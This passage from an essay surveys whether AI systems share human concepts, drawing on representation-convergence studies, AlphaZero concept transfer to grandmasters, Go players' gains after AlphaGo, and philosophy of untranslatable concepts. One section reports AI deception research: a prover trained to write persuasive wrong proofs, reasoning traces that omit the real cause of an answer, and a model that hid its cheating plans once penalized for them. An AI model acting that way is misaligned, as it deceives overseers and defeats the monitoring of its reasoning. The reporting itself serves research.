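or zero if the original score is below *c*. If the original score were 0.30 and shuffling alone could produce 0.25, the corrected score would be just 0.07.

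They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between each measure of similarity and the language model's ability.

| What the measure compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities between all pairs of inputs (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape, after rotating one set of points to fit the other (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
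| Which inputs are the ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The measures that compare everything at once lost about half of their correlation with ability, while the neighbour measure lost almost none. Gröger and colleagues also found that models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. They propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods but not on one overall map. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same map would have the same neighbourhoods.

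*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. To separate the two, the paper links all the inputs for each model in the shortest possible network, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. More able models shared more links even after the correction, but the trend faded when the links also had to have similar lengths. The paper concludes that models converge on which things are related, at every scale, but much less on distances.

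Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both findings in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. You's global measure therefore mostly repeats a local one. They also show that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, correcting the best match across layers turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its original direction. They think global convergence is still an open question.

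All of these studies support some agreement about near neighbours, which is probably the kind most relevant to concepts, since a concept groups things together. Yet two networks could group things the same way and still represent different concepts. Philosophers call one version of this the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a detector fires for horses and for cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle questions like this, and that researchers should look more closely at how a system uses its representations in a task.

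### A shared world or shared teachers

Even perfect agreement between today's networks would not show that they had found the structure of the world, because they all learned from data that people made. Photographers choose something worth looking at and put it near the middle of the frame, and caption writers mention what other people would notice. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed convergence partly to shared training data. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained directly on captions matched language models better than the other vision models did.

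Huh's team worked out how similar colours are from how often they appear together in images, and separately from how language models use colour words. Both methods produced roughly the same arrangement, which resembled the one people perceive. This could be because colour has a structure that any learner would discover, or because both methods depend on human vision. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor with different sensitivities, and the language models learned from people with those same eyes. Bees see ultraviolet, so they would sort some flowers differently by colour.

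Smell provides slightly better evidence for convergence, because it involves animals that haven't learned from human writing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that arranges molecules by how they smell. The same arrangement predicts receptor, brain and behavioural responses to odours in distantly related species. But those species share our planet's chemistry and a very distant ancestor, and either could explain the result.

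Researchers would need a learner that is less dependent on people to separate the world's influence on concepts from human influence. They could train one network on video from cameras that a machine pointed at random, covering wavelengths that people can't see, and compare it with a network trained on ordinary photographs. If both networks grouped trees, rivers and animals in the same ways, those groupings would come mostly from the world. The superlearner that David Silver's company wants to build would be an even better test, provided it is ever built and nobody designs its environment around human categories.

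How people build networks may be another cause of convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that designs that run well on the available chips tend to succeed. Networks might therefore converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also expect their hypothesis to fail for specialised systems. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

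### What would make a concept alien

In 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described advanced AI as an "alien mind". According to Pierucci and colleagues, he was referring mainly to its origins and abilities. These systems come from a process very unlike biological evolution, and they surpass people at some things while remaining different at others, so no single scale can compare them with us. A mind could be alien in this sense and still have no concepts that we lack.

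An idea that nobody would have thought of can still fit human concepts. For example, a machine might suggest an experiment that no chemist would have considered but that chemists could fully understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter definition of an alien concept in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some of a machine's concepts will be unfamiliar to people, but people could learn many of them with effort and a good explanation. Only those that remained untranslatable even then would count as alien. If a network relied heavily on alien concepts, researchers could never fully explain it from its internal workings.

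Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, a view they call Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important in that behaviour, given enough time and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class of systems or argue that either form is true. They argue convincingly that their field depends on the weak form, but this doesn't show that the weak form is true.

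### Counting the inexpressible

Pierucci and colleagues take seriously the opposite possibility, that a model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call such a distinction a *xeno-representation*. Part of their case is a counting argument. They treat any set of a network's possible internal states as a property, so a network with *N* states has 2^*N* properties. A toy network of ten on-off units has 1,024 states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, or about 10^308. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10^148 different strings of 100 characters, so fewer than one property in 10^160 could have a description of that length. If the number of states is infinite, some properties have no finite description.

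The arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning applies to a collection of 1,024 books. It also has about 10^308 possible subsets, almost none of which has a short description, but that doesn't make the books hard to understand. Most of the subsets are arbitrary and of no use to a reader. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the same is true of networks. They require a representation to be stable and to play a part in the model's computation, and they leave open whether trained models have any xeno-representations.

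The infinite form of the counting argument also has no implications for trained models, because any distinction a real network uses has a finite description. Somebody could write down all the network's connection strengths and then specify "the inputs that push this unit above 0.5". So no real network can use a property that lacks a finite description.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a finite description can be far too long to understand. For a network with a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each, the complete description would be two terabytes long. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about real networks, where the gap is between short descriptions and impractically long ones. A trained network might depend on distinctions that nobody can describe in much less than two terabytes. But training tends to favour patterns that apply to many inputs, and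 these often have short descriptions, so we can't tell how likely a network is to depend on such distinctions by counting possible properties.

### Looking for concepts without names

Pierucci and colleagues argue more convincingly that the evidence so far comes mostly from methods that start with a human concept and look for it. To train a detector for deception, for example, someone has to collect examples and label them as deceptive, and this method can't find a distinction that nobody has thought to label. Even methods that don't begin with labels usually count as successful only if a person can name what they found. Researchers have found representations of refusal, truthfulness, sentiment and many other familiar things inside language models, but this may not show that models think mostly in human terms.

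A readable label can also be misleading. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, a popular tool for extracting features from a network found some that matched understandable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation, which may have depended on something else.

They propose starting from the network instead. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs reliably, strengthen or remove it to see whether the network's behaviour changes consistently, and only then ask what it means. A pattern that passed the first two tests would be a candidate xeno-representation if every attempt to interpret it failed.

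Their imagined example is a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the obvious object turns out to be background. "An expectation that later proves wrong" covers all of these, though perhaps not exactly. This example shows how hard the third test would be. Anyone who can describe a feature well enough to make it plausible has already started to translate it. If nobody can describe it, the researchers may not have tried hard enough.

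Pierucci and colleagues report that Gurnee and others at Anthropic used a method called the Jacobian lens to find patterns of a model's internal activity that make particular words more likely later in its output. The Anthropic researchers call the set of these patterns *J-space* and describe it as a kind of global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness for information that is available to the whole mind and can be reported.

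J-space is good evidence that some of a model's internal activity corresponds to things it can put into words. By design, it leaves out activity that influences the output without making particular words more likely. A concept that has no word could appear there only as a mixture of words, if at all.

What lies outside J-space isn't necessarily alien. Much of it may be routine work that doesn't need to be mentioned, such as keeping track of grammar or of a position in a sentence. Similarly, people can't report how they keep their balance, but physiologists can describe it in ordinary scientific terms.

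### Davidson's objection

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose that another mind's concepts are completely untranslatable. He reasoned that to treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to take some of them as claims that could be true or false, and find out what they are about. Doing that would already be the start of a translation, and if we couldn't do it, we would have no reason to call the noises a language.

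He also doubts that we could clearly identify partial failures. To begin at all, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about most ordinary things. If a sentence then makes no sense, the speaker may have a different concept, or the same concept and a strange belief, and nothing settles which.

Davidson's argument works well against the idea that an AI might think entirely in terms we could never grasp. If an AI designs battery cells that work, people can connect its internal states to ions, voltages and heat, and so begin to translate them. Pierucci and colleagues would show that a xeno-representation exists by finding which inputs activate it and what it changes. Davidson could reply that this already partly interprets it.

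Davidson's argument is weaker against the possibility that a mostly familiar mind has a few alien concepts. Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, imagined a world whose inhabitants never developed beyond the mental age of nine. They could talk to an adult physicist about tables, food and the weather, and they would have good reason to think the physicist also made sense on other subjects, but they would never understand general relativity. We might be in the same position with a superhuman learner, and we could have evidence of it, such as devices that work for reasons nobody can follow. Explanatory Optimism denies that adults with good tools resemble Nagel's nine-year-olds, but neither side has proved its case.

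### Dropsy, fairness and good manners

The evidence that machines and humans form similar concepts is strongest for concepts like object, number and temperature, which help almost any learner predict almost any part of the world. Many human concepts seem to depend more on human society or biology. Politeness exists only in societies with rules about manners, and what counts as a comfortable room depends on how human bodies regulate heat.

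A machine could predict how people apply a concept without finding the concept useful itself. Doctors once diagnosed many patients with dropsy, a swelling of the body that doctors now regard as a symptom of several conditions, including heart failure and kidney disease. A modern doctor who had read enough old textbooks could say which patients an eighteenth-century physician would have diagnosed with dropsy, but would not base a treatment on that diagnosis. A superhuman learner could treat some of our concepts the same way. It might accurately predict which remarks we would call rude, but use quite different categories to decide what to say.

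The theorem about natural latents helps distinguish concepts a machine could understand from those it would form on its own. "Comfortable" is easy to translate for anyone who understands temperature, because it is a range, perhaps from 18 to 24°C. A machine with no interest in people would have no reason to mark off that range, but it would understand the idea once someone explained it.

Politeness may be a natural latent for a learner that studies people. An observer who watches a few residents of a town greet one another can work out the local rules. After that, the observer learns little more about how the others will behave from any one resident's greeting. If that is roughly right, any system that has to predict the residents would benefit from discovering the rules, even if it had never read about etiquette. A system that never deals with people would not discover them. Whether a concept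 is natural therefore depends partly on which parts of the world a learner has to predict.

People's idea of fairness seems to combine equal division with local customs. Any two bargainers might arrive at equal division because it treats them the same, and an AI could derive it from mathematics. The customs are harder to predict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. When Henrich and colleagues organised the game in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer in each society ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people sometimes rejected offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it, which an AI could learn about only from people.

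Beauty is harder to classify. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that flowers are evidence of objective beauty, because they evolved to attract insects and yet humans find them beautiful too. But some flowers evolved to attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, and most people find those disgusting. We may admire roses because we share some preferences with bees, such as for bright colours and symmetry. If so, a machine that had neither our ancestry nor our writing would have no particular reason to find roses beautiful.

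## Whether machines can explain what they know to people

Even if people could in principle understand every concept that a superhuman learner uses, someone would still have to translate those concepts for them, and the learner might have no reason to help.

### Who needs the explanation

Any mind with limited memory and time gains from compact, reusable ideas, but people may not be able to follow them. Programmers give the parts of a program meaningful names and add comments to explain what each step is for. The compiler, which turns their text into instructions for a processor, usually discards the names and comments. The compiled program works just as well but is very hard to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which take up less space than the original data but don't necessarily help anyone understand it.

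Programmers keep a program's readable source code because they expect to change the program later. An AI would have a similar reason to put its knowledge in human terms, but only as long as people had to check, approve or use the result.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation depends on which concepts the listener already has and what the listener wants to do with it. The owner of an electric car needs to know how hot the battery can safely get, an inspector needs to know how it could fail, and a chemist who hopes to design the next one needs to know the principle behind the current one.

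A system that depends on people's approval may give them a false explanation because it is easier to accept than the true one. Testing whether people can do something they couldn't do before the explanation is therefore better than asking whether they feel they understand it. Chess is convenient for this test because machines play far better than people and a strong program can score every answer.

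### Human ideas in a self-taught program

The easiest machine knowledge to explain would be knowledge that people already have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. They took 100,000 positions from human games and used software to calculate the value of a human concept in each, such as whether a player is in check or how many pieces each side has. They then fed the positions to AlphaZero's network, recorded the activity of one layer, and fitted a *probe*, a simple weighted sum of that activity, to predict the concept's value. If a probe predicts the value accurately in new positions, that layer contains the information in an easily accessible form.

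The team repeated this for every layer at many points in training. They tested for the components of Stockfish's evaluation of a position and 116 other concepts that they defined, and the probes detected many of them. The probes did badly before the network was trained, and for many concepts they stayed inaccurate until about step 32,000 of a million, then improved rapidly.

AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess, though. It started with different openings from the ones people first favoured, and it played a greater variety of moves. Some human concepts also became harder to find in the network as it grew stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for the pieces on the board became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers, and the match with Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell. AlphaZero may have replaced these simple formulas with something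 better, which the probes would miss because they can detect only concepts that somebody has already defined. The probes also can't show whether the network uses the information they find.

### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that people did not already have. Before each move, AlphaZero's search explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with others it had considered and rejected. At each step *t* of a continuation, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, *z*ₜ. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, with as few significant entries as possible, that satisfied

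*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected) at every step *t*.

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. So *v* picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the rejected plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Each *v* is a candidate concept that nobody has to name in advance.

Most candidates were useless because they matched ideas people already knew or applied to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, the team used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then trained an earlier, weaker AlphaZero on some of the positions that illustrated each concept and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could reproduce them about as well as patterns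 from AlphaZero's games.

The researchers taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's answers | Solved afterwards |
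|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely for players who already search for strange moves routinely. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

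In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one line of play, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. If Black's pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses the game.

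Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas in human chess, but AlphaZero seemed to combine them in a new way. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the underlying concept, but they warn that their words may not capture it and concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, even though no one could say precisely what the lesson was.

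So the grandmasters learned a skill by example, much as traditional cooks learned to add ash to maize. That may be enough for playing chess, but it would not satisfy an inspector who needs to know why a battery is safe. The result is also limited because the filtering kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from a small set of examples. It would have removed any idea too difficult to teach this way, along with the useless ones.

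### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a larger test, because thousands of professionals have been able to study superhuman programs for years. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in total. For each move, the Go program KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns to estimate how much worse the player's choice was than its own. By this measure, the quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

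The team also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in their records. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the quality index. After it arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Players also started departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

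Go players might have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games had already reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also got better at responding to moves that KataGo would not have chosen, which would have interrupted any memorised sequence.

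A natural experiment suggests that AI, rather than other changes in professional Go, caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports research by Choi and colleagues that found little change in the quality of play until a free program became available in early 2017, months after people could first study AlphaGo's games. Being able to use a program to analyze any position seems to have helped players more than studying those games.

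*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and finds that AI caused only a modest, brief disruption in opening moves. Its measure uses the first two moves, which leave little room for new ideas, whereas Shin's team looked at 60 moves. Human play may also already have been moving toward AI's style. *Hybrid social learning* describes an analysis of 300 years of human games in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with players' moves more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017.

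Knowledge that enters human culture can later be lost. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested how long a machine's discovery lasts among people after the machine is gone. The 1,155 participants each chose ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because they led to the 400-point links. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered this strategy.

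The researchers put three machine players, which had learned the strategy, into the first generation of 15 other groups. Each later player chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that player's average score but not whether it was a person or a machine. The strategy lasted through all four later generations in nine groups and died out in the other six. In each later generation of the 15 groups, 30% to 50% of the people could also describe the strategy in writing.

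People could state this strategy in one sentence and see from the scores that it worked, yet six of the 15 groups still lost it. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with the discoveries of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions, but the program has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. A superhuman learner might well have both kinds of knowledge, and people could benefit enormously from the second kind while learning only the answers.

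### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters could discuss AlphaZero's ideas more easily if the ideas had names. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts people need to learn and for human concepts people want machines to follow.

If researchers find a unit in a language model that responds to positive and negative remarks and call it a sentiment unit, they are more likely to assume that the model divides remarks as people do. Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's version its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. A new word can also combine with old ones. People who know the word "house" can talk about a houseboat or a courthouse without having to describe a house each time.

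They tested the idea on a language model, which turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. They added new words and adjusted only the numbers for those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After training on examples of preferred answers, one new word let people control the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. The researchers also created a word for the model's own idea of a good answer, and used it to explore what sort of answer the model rates highly.

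Hewitt and colleagues accept the objection that existing words may be enough to describe anything in a sufficiently long sentence, but reply that long descriptions make communication clumsy. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve, rather than close as some object, because a machine that can do things no person can do probably has more concepts we lack.

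A name doesn't explain anything, however, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model can be trained to use a word consistently, but people still have to study examples to find out what it means. Physicists used the word "entropy" for years before they understood it as a measure of the number of ways a system's particles can be arranged. A machine could supply thousands of useful words faster than people could learn them, and any that even an expert with a patient teacher couldn't understand would remain labels for alien concepts.

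### The cost of readable answers

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model writes in human words, but training can make its writing harder to follow. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answers to simple school mathematics problems. People with limited time then made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging whether its solutions were correct.

The team then trained a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier, which judged the prover's solutions. In its helpful role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned from both, so it became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that were easy to check.

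People got better at judging the helpful solutions too, although no person took part in the training. However, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, and people got worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky solutions. A system that learns what makes an argument easy to accept can use that skill for false arguments, and this experiment trained one model to write both helpful and sneaky solutions.

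The same tension affects the notes that newer models write while working on a problem, often called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. An early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was often hard to read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote strange, partly unreadable reasoning and then a clear final answer. The reasoning was less readable on harder questions.

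The strange passages seemed to matter, since a model's accuracy fell by 53% when it had to answer from the readable parts alone. But when Jose had models attempt the same question repeatedly, their less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed. So he could not tell whether the models had developed a useful private shorthand or the odd text was mostly a by-product of training.

Readable reasoning can also be misleading. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. In cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Someone reading the models' reasoning would usually have found a plausible argument that left out a real cause of the answer.

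Developers can't make a model's written reasoning trustworthy simply by punishing thoughts they don't like. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat. When strongly penalized for such thoughts, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. More capable systems may stop writing thoughts that people can read unless developers accept some loss of performance to keep them readable.

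### Proofs that people can check but not follow

In mathematics, people can trust a result without understanding the reasoning behind it. AlphaProof, for example, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that allows software to check them. If the software accepts a proof, mathematicians can be almost certain that the conclusion follows, whoever wrote it and however strange the argument is.

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check quickly, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. But a mathematician who needed two weeks to understand each manuscript would take almost 28 years to get through them all.

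Mathematicians had a similar experience long before language models. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians were unhappy with it. William Thurston later wrote that they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, though few seriously doubted it.

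Understanding has practical value, too. A mathematician who knows why a proof works, and not only that the theorem is true, can reuse the proof's central idea on another problem. Someone also has to understand what a formal statement means, even if nobody understands its proof. Suppose a programmer wants to prove something about a type of equation but mistakenly defines the type so that no equation satisfies it. Any claim about "all" equations of that type is then true, since there are none, and Lean will accept a proof that is irrelevant to the original problem.

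A proof that software has checked is a good starting point for an explanation. An AI could write a readable version, and a student who suspected a gap could ask for the formal details and have software check them. In biology, a student who doubted an AI's account of a disease might have to wait for an experiment.

### Could people understand anything?

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument builds on the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also follow any program step by step, so Deutsch thinks an AI could differ from us only in speed and memory. People can increase both by using computers.

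A network with a trillion connection strengths might perform about a trillion multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one multiplication a second without sleeping would need almost 32,000 years to do the same, and would probably still have no idea why the network produced that token. Understanding a process usually requires a much shorter account of what its steps achieve.

Deutsch would agree, since he sees explanation as the creative work of finding such an account. But the argument from computers shows only that people could reproduce anything a machine does, not that they could find a short explanation or recognise one.

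Some facts may not have a short explanation for anyone. Computers have worked out the result, with perfect play, of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and in one of these positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can make little sense of most of those moves. The database of these positions contains only the results of a huge calculation, so it has no concept that people lack. A superhuman learner could succeed partly through calculations like this, and if it failed to explain them, that would not mean its ideas were beyond us.

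The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are explanations that humans cannot understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. Monkeys cannot understand the theory of electrons, and he sees no reason why evolution should have made humans able to understand everything. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about brains by observing them, and McGinn argues that neither method can give us the concept that would connect the two.

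Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, while people can understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. He took this as a sign that the answer isn't beyond us. But someone can understand a question without being able to understand its answer. The people in Nagel's example, who never develop beyond the mental age of nine, could ask why the Sun shines but never be able to follow an answer that involves nuclear fusion.

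Nagel had already proposed a different limit in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by listening for echoes, and he argued that a complete physical description of a bat would not tell us what this is like for the bat. He concluded that there may be facts humans could never grasp, because grasping them would require a different kind of mind.

This matters less for machine science than it may seem. A person can design sonar without knowing what echolocation feels like, and could understand a machine's theory of batteries without sharing its experience, if it has any. McGinn's closure would matter more, but we can't confirm an example of it. As Davidson's argument suggests, we would already partly understand anything we could describe well enough to identify, and anything else might only be a problem nobody has solved yet.

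People may also disagree because they have different audiences in mind. Deutsch considers what humanity could understand with no deadline, but a regulator might have to decide by next month whether to approve a new battery. Even if Deutsch is right, the regulator can't use an explanation that takes 20 years of study to follow.

### Life beside a science we can't follow

In 2000, *Nature* published Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Enhanced people, called metahumans, do all the original research and share it among themselves in a form that ordinary human brains can't receive. Human scientists haven't submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Instead, they interpret the metahumans' work by studying the rare translated papers and taking apart metahuman devices to see how they work.

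Critics in the story call this a waste of time because metahumans already know the answers. The editorial replies that people gain understanding from it and may discover uses that metahumans overlooked. Go professionals already do something similar when they study a program's moves, but unlike Chiang's scientists, they can test the program on any position and measure their progress by playing.

Chiang's humans no longer lead science, but they still seem to control their own lives. People who depended on a superhuman AI would also have to tell it what to do, and it is hard to instruct something whose options you can't imagine. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates this with a series of memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants.

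In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They end up breeding anteaters on enormous farms and releasing them beside the ants, so that there are more anteaters to kill. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm, and the humans can't explain it to them afterwards. In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to take actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

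Another group of humans sets up a council to decide what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. The council chooses to send some ants through space at close to light speed, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies grow. Conitzer doubts that this question has a right answer, since an ant that could understand spaceships would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up and tried to make ants comfortable, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

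The comparison with ants may make the problem look harder than it is for us. Ants can't ask questions, write things down or train their young for 20 years to understand a difficult subject. Conitzer considers whether language and culture will let people keep up, but he thinks they could only if nothing important is permanently beyond our understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already be close to our limit, because people still have no good intuitive understanding of it a century after its discovery.

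Physicists disagree about what quantum theory means, but they can use its equations to predict experiments extremely accurately and to design lasers and computer chips. They have learned to reason reliably about something they can't picture. People might learn to reason this way about some of a machine's ideas, provided they could test the predictions themselves.

People can also judge some results without understanding the reasons behind them. An ant colony would do better with the antifungal drug even though no ant knew what it was, and patients can tell whether a treatment makes them feel better. This works when the effects are quick and easy to notice. If an AI proposed to change ocean chemistry and any harm would take a century to appear, people who couldn't follow its reasoning would have to decide whether to trust it long before they could see the result.
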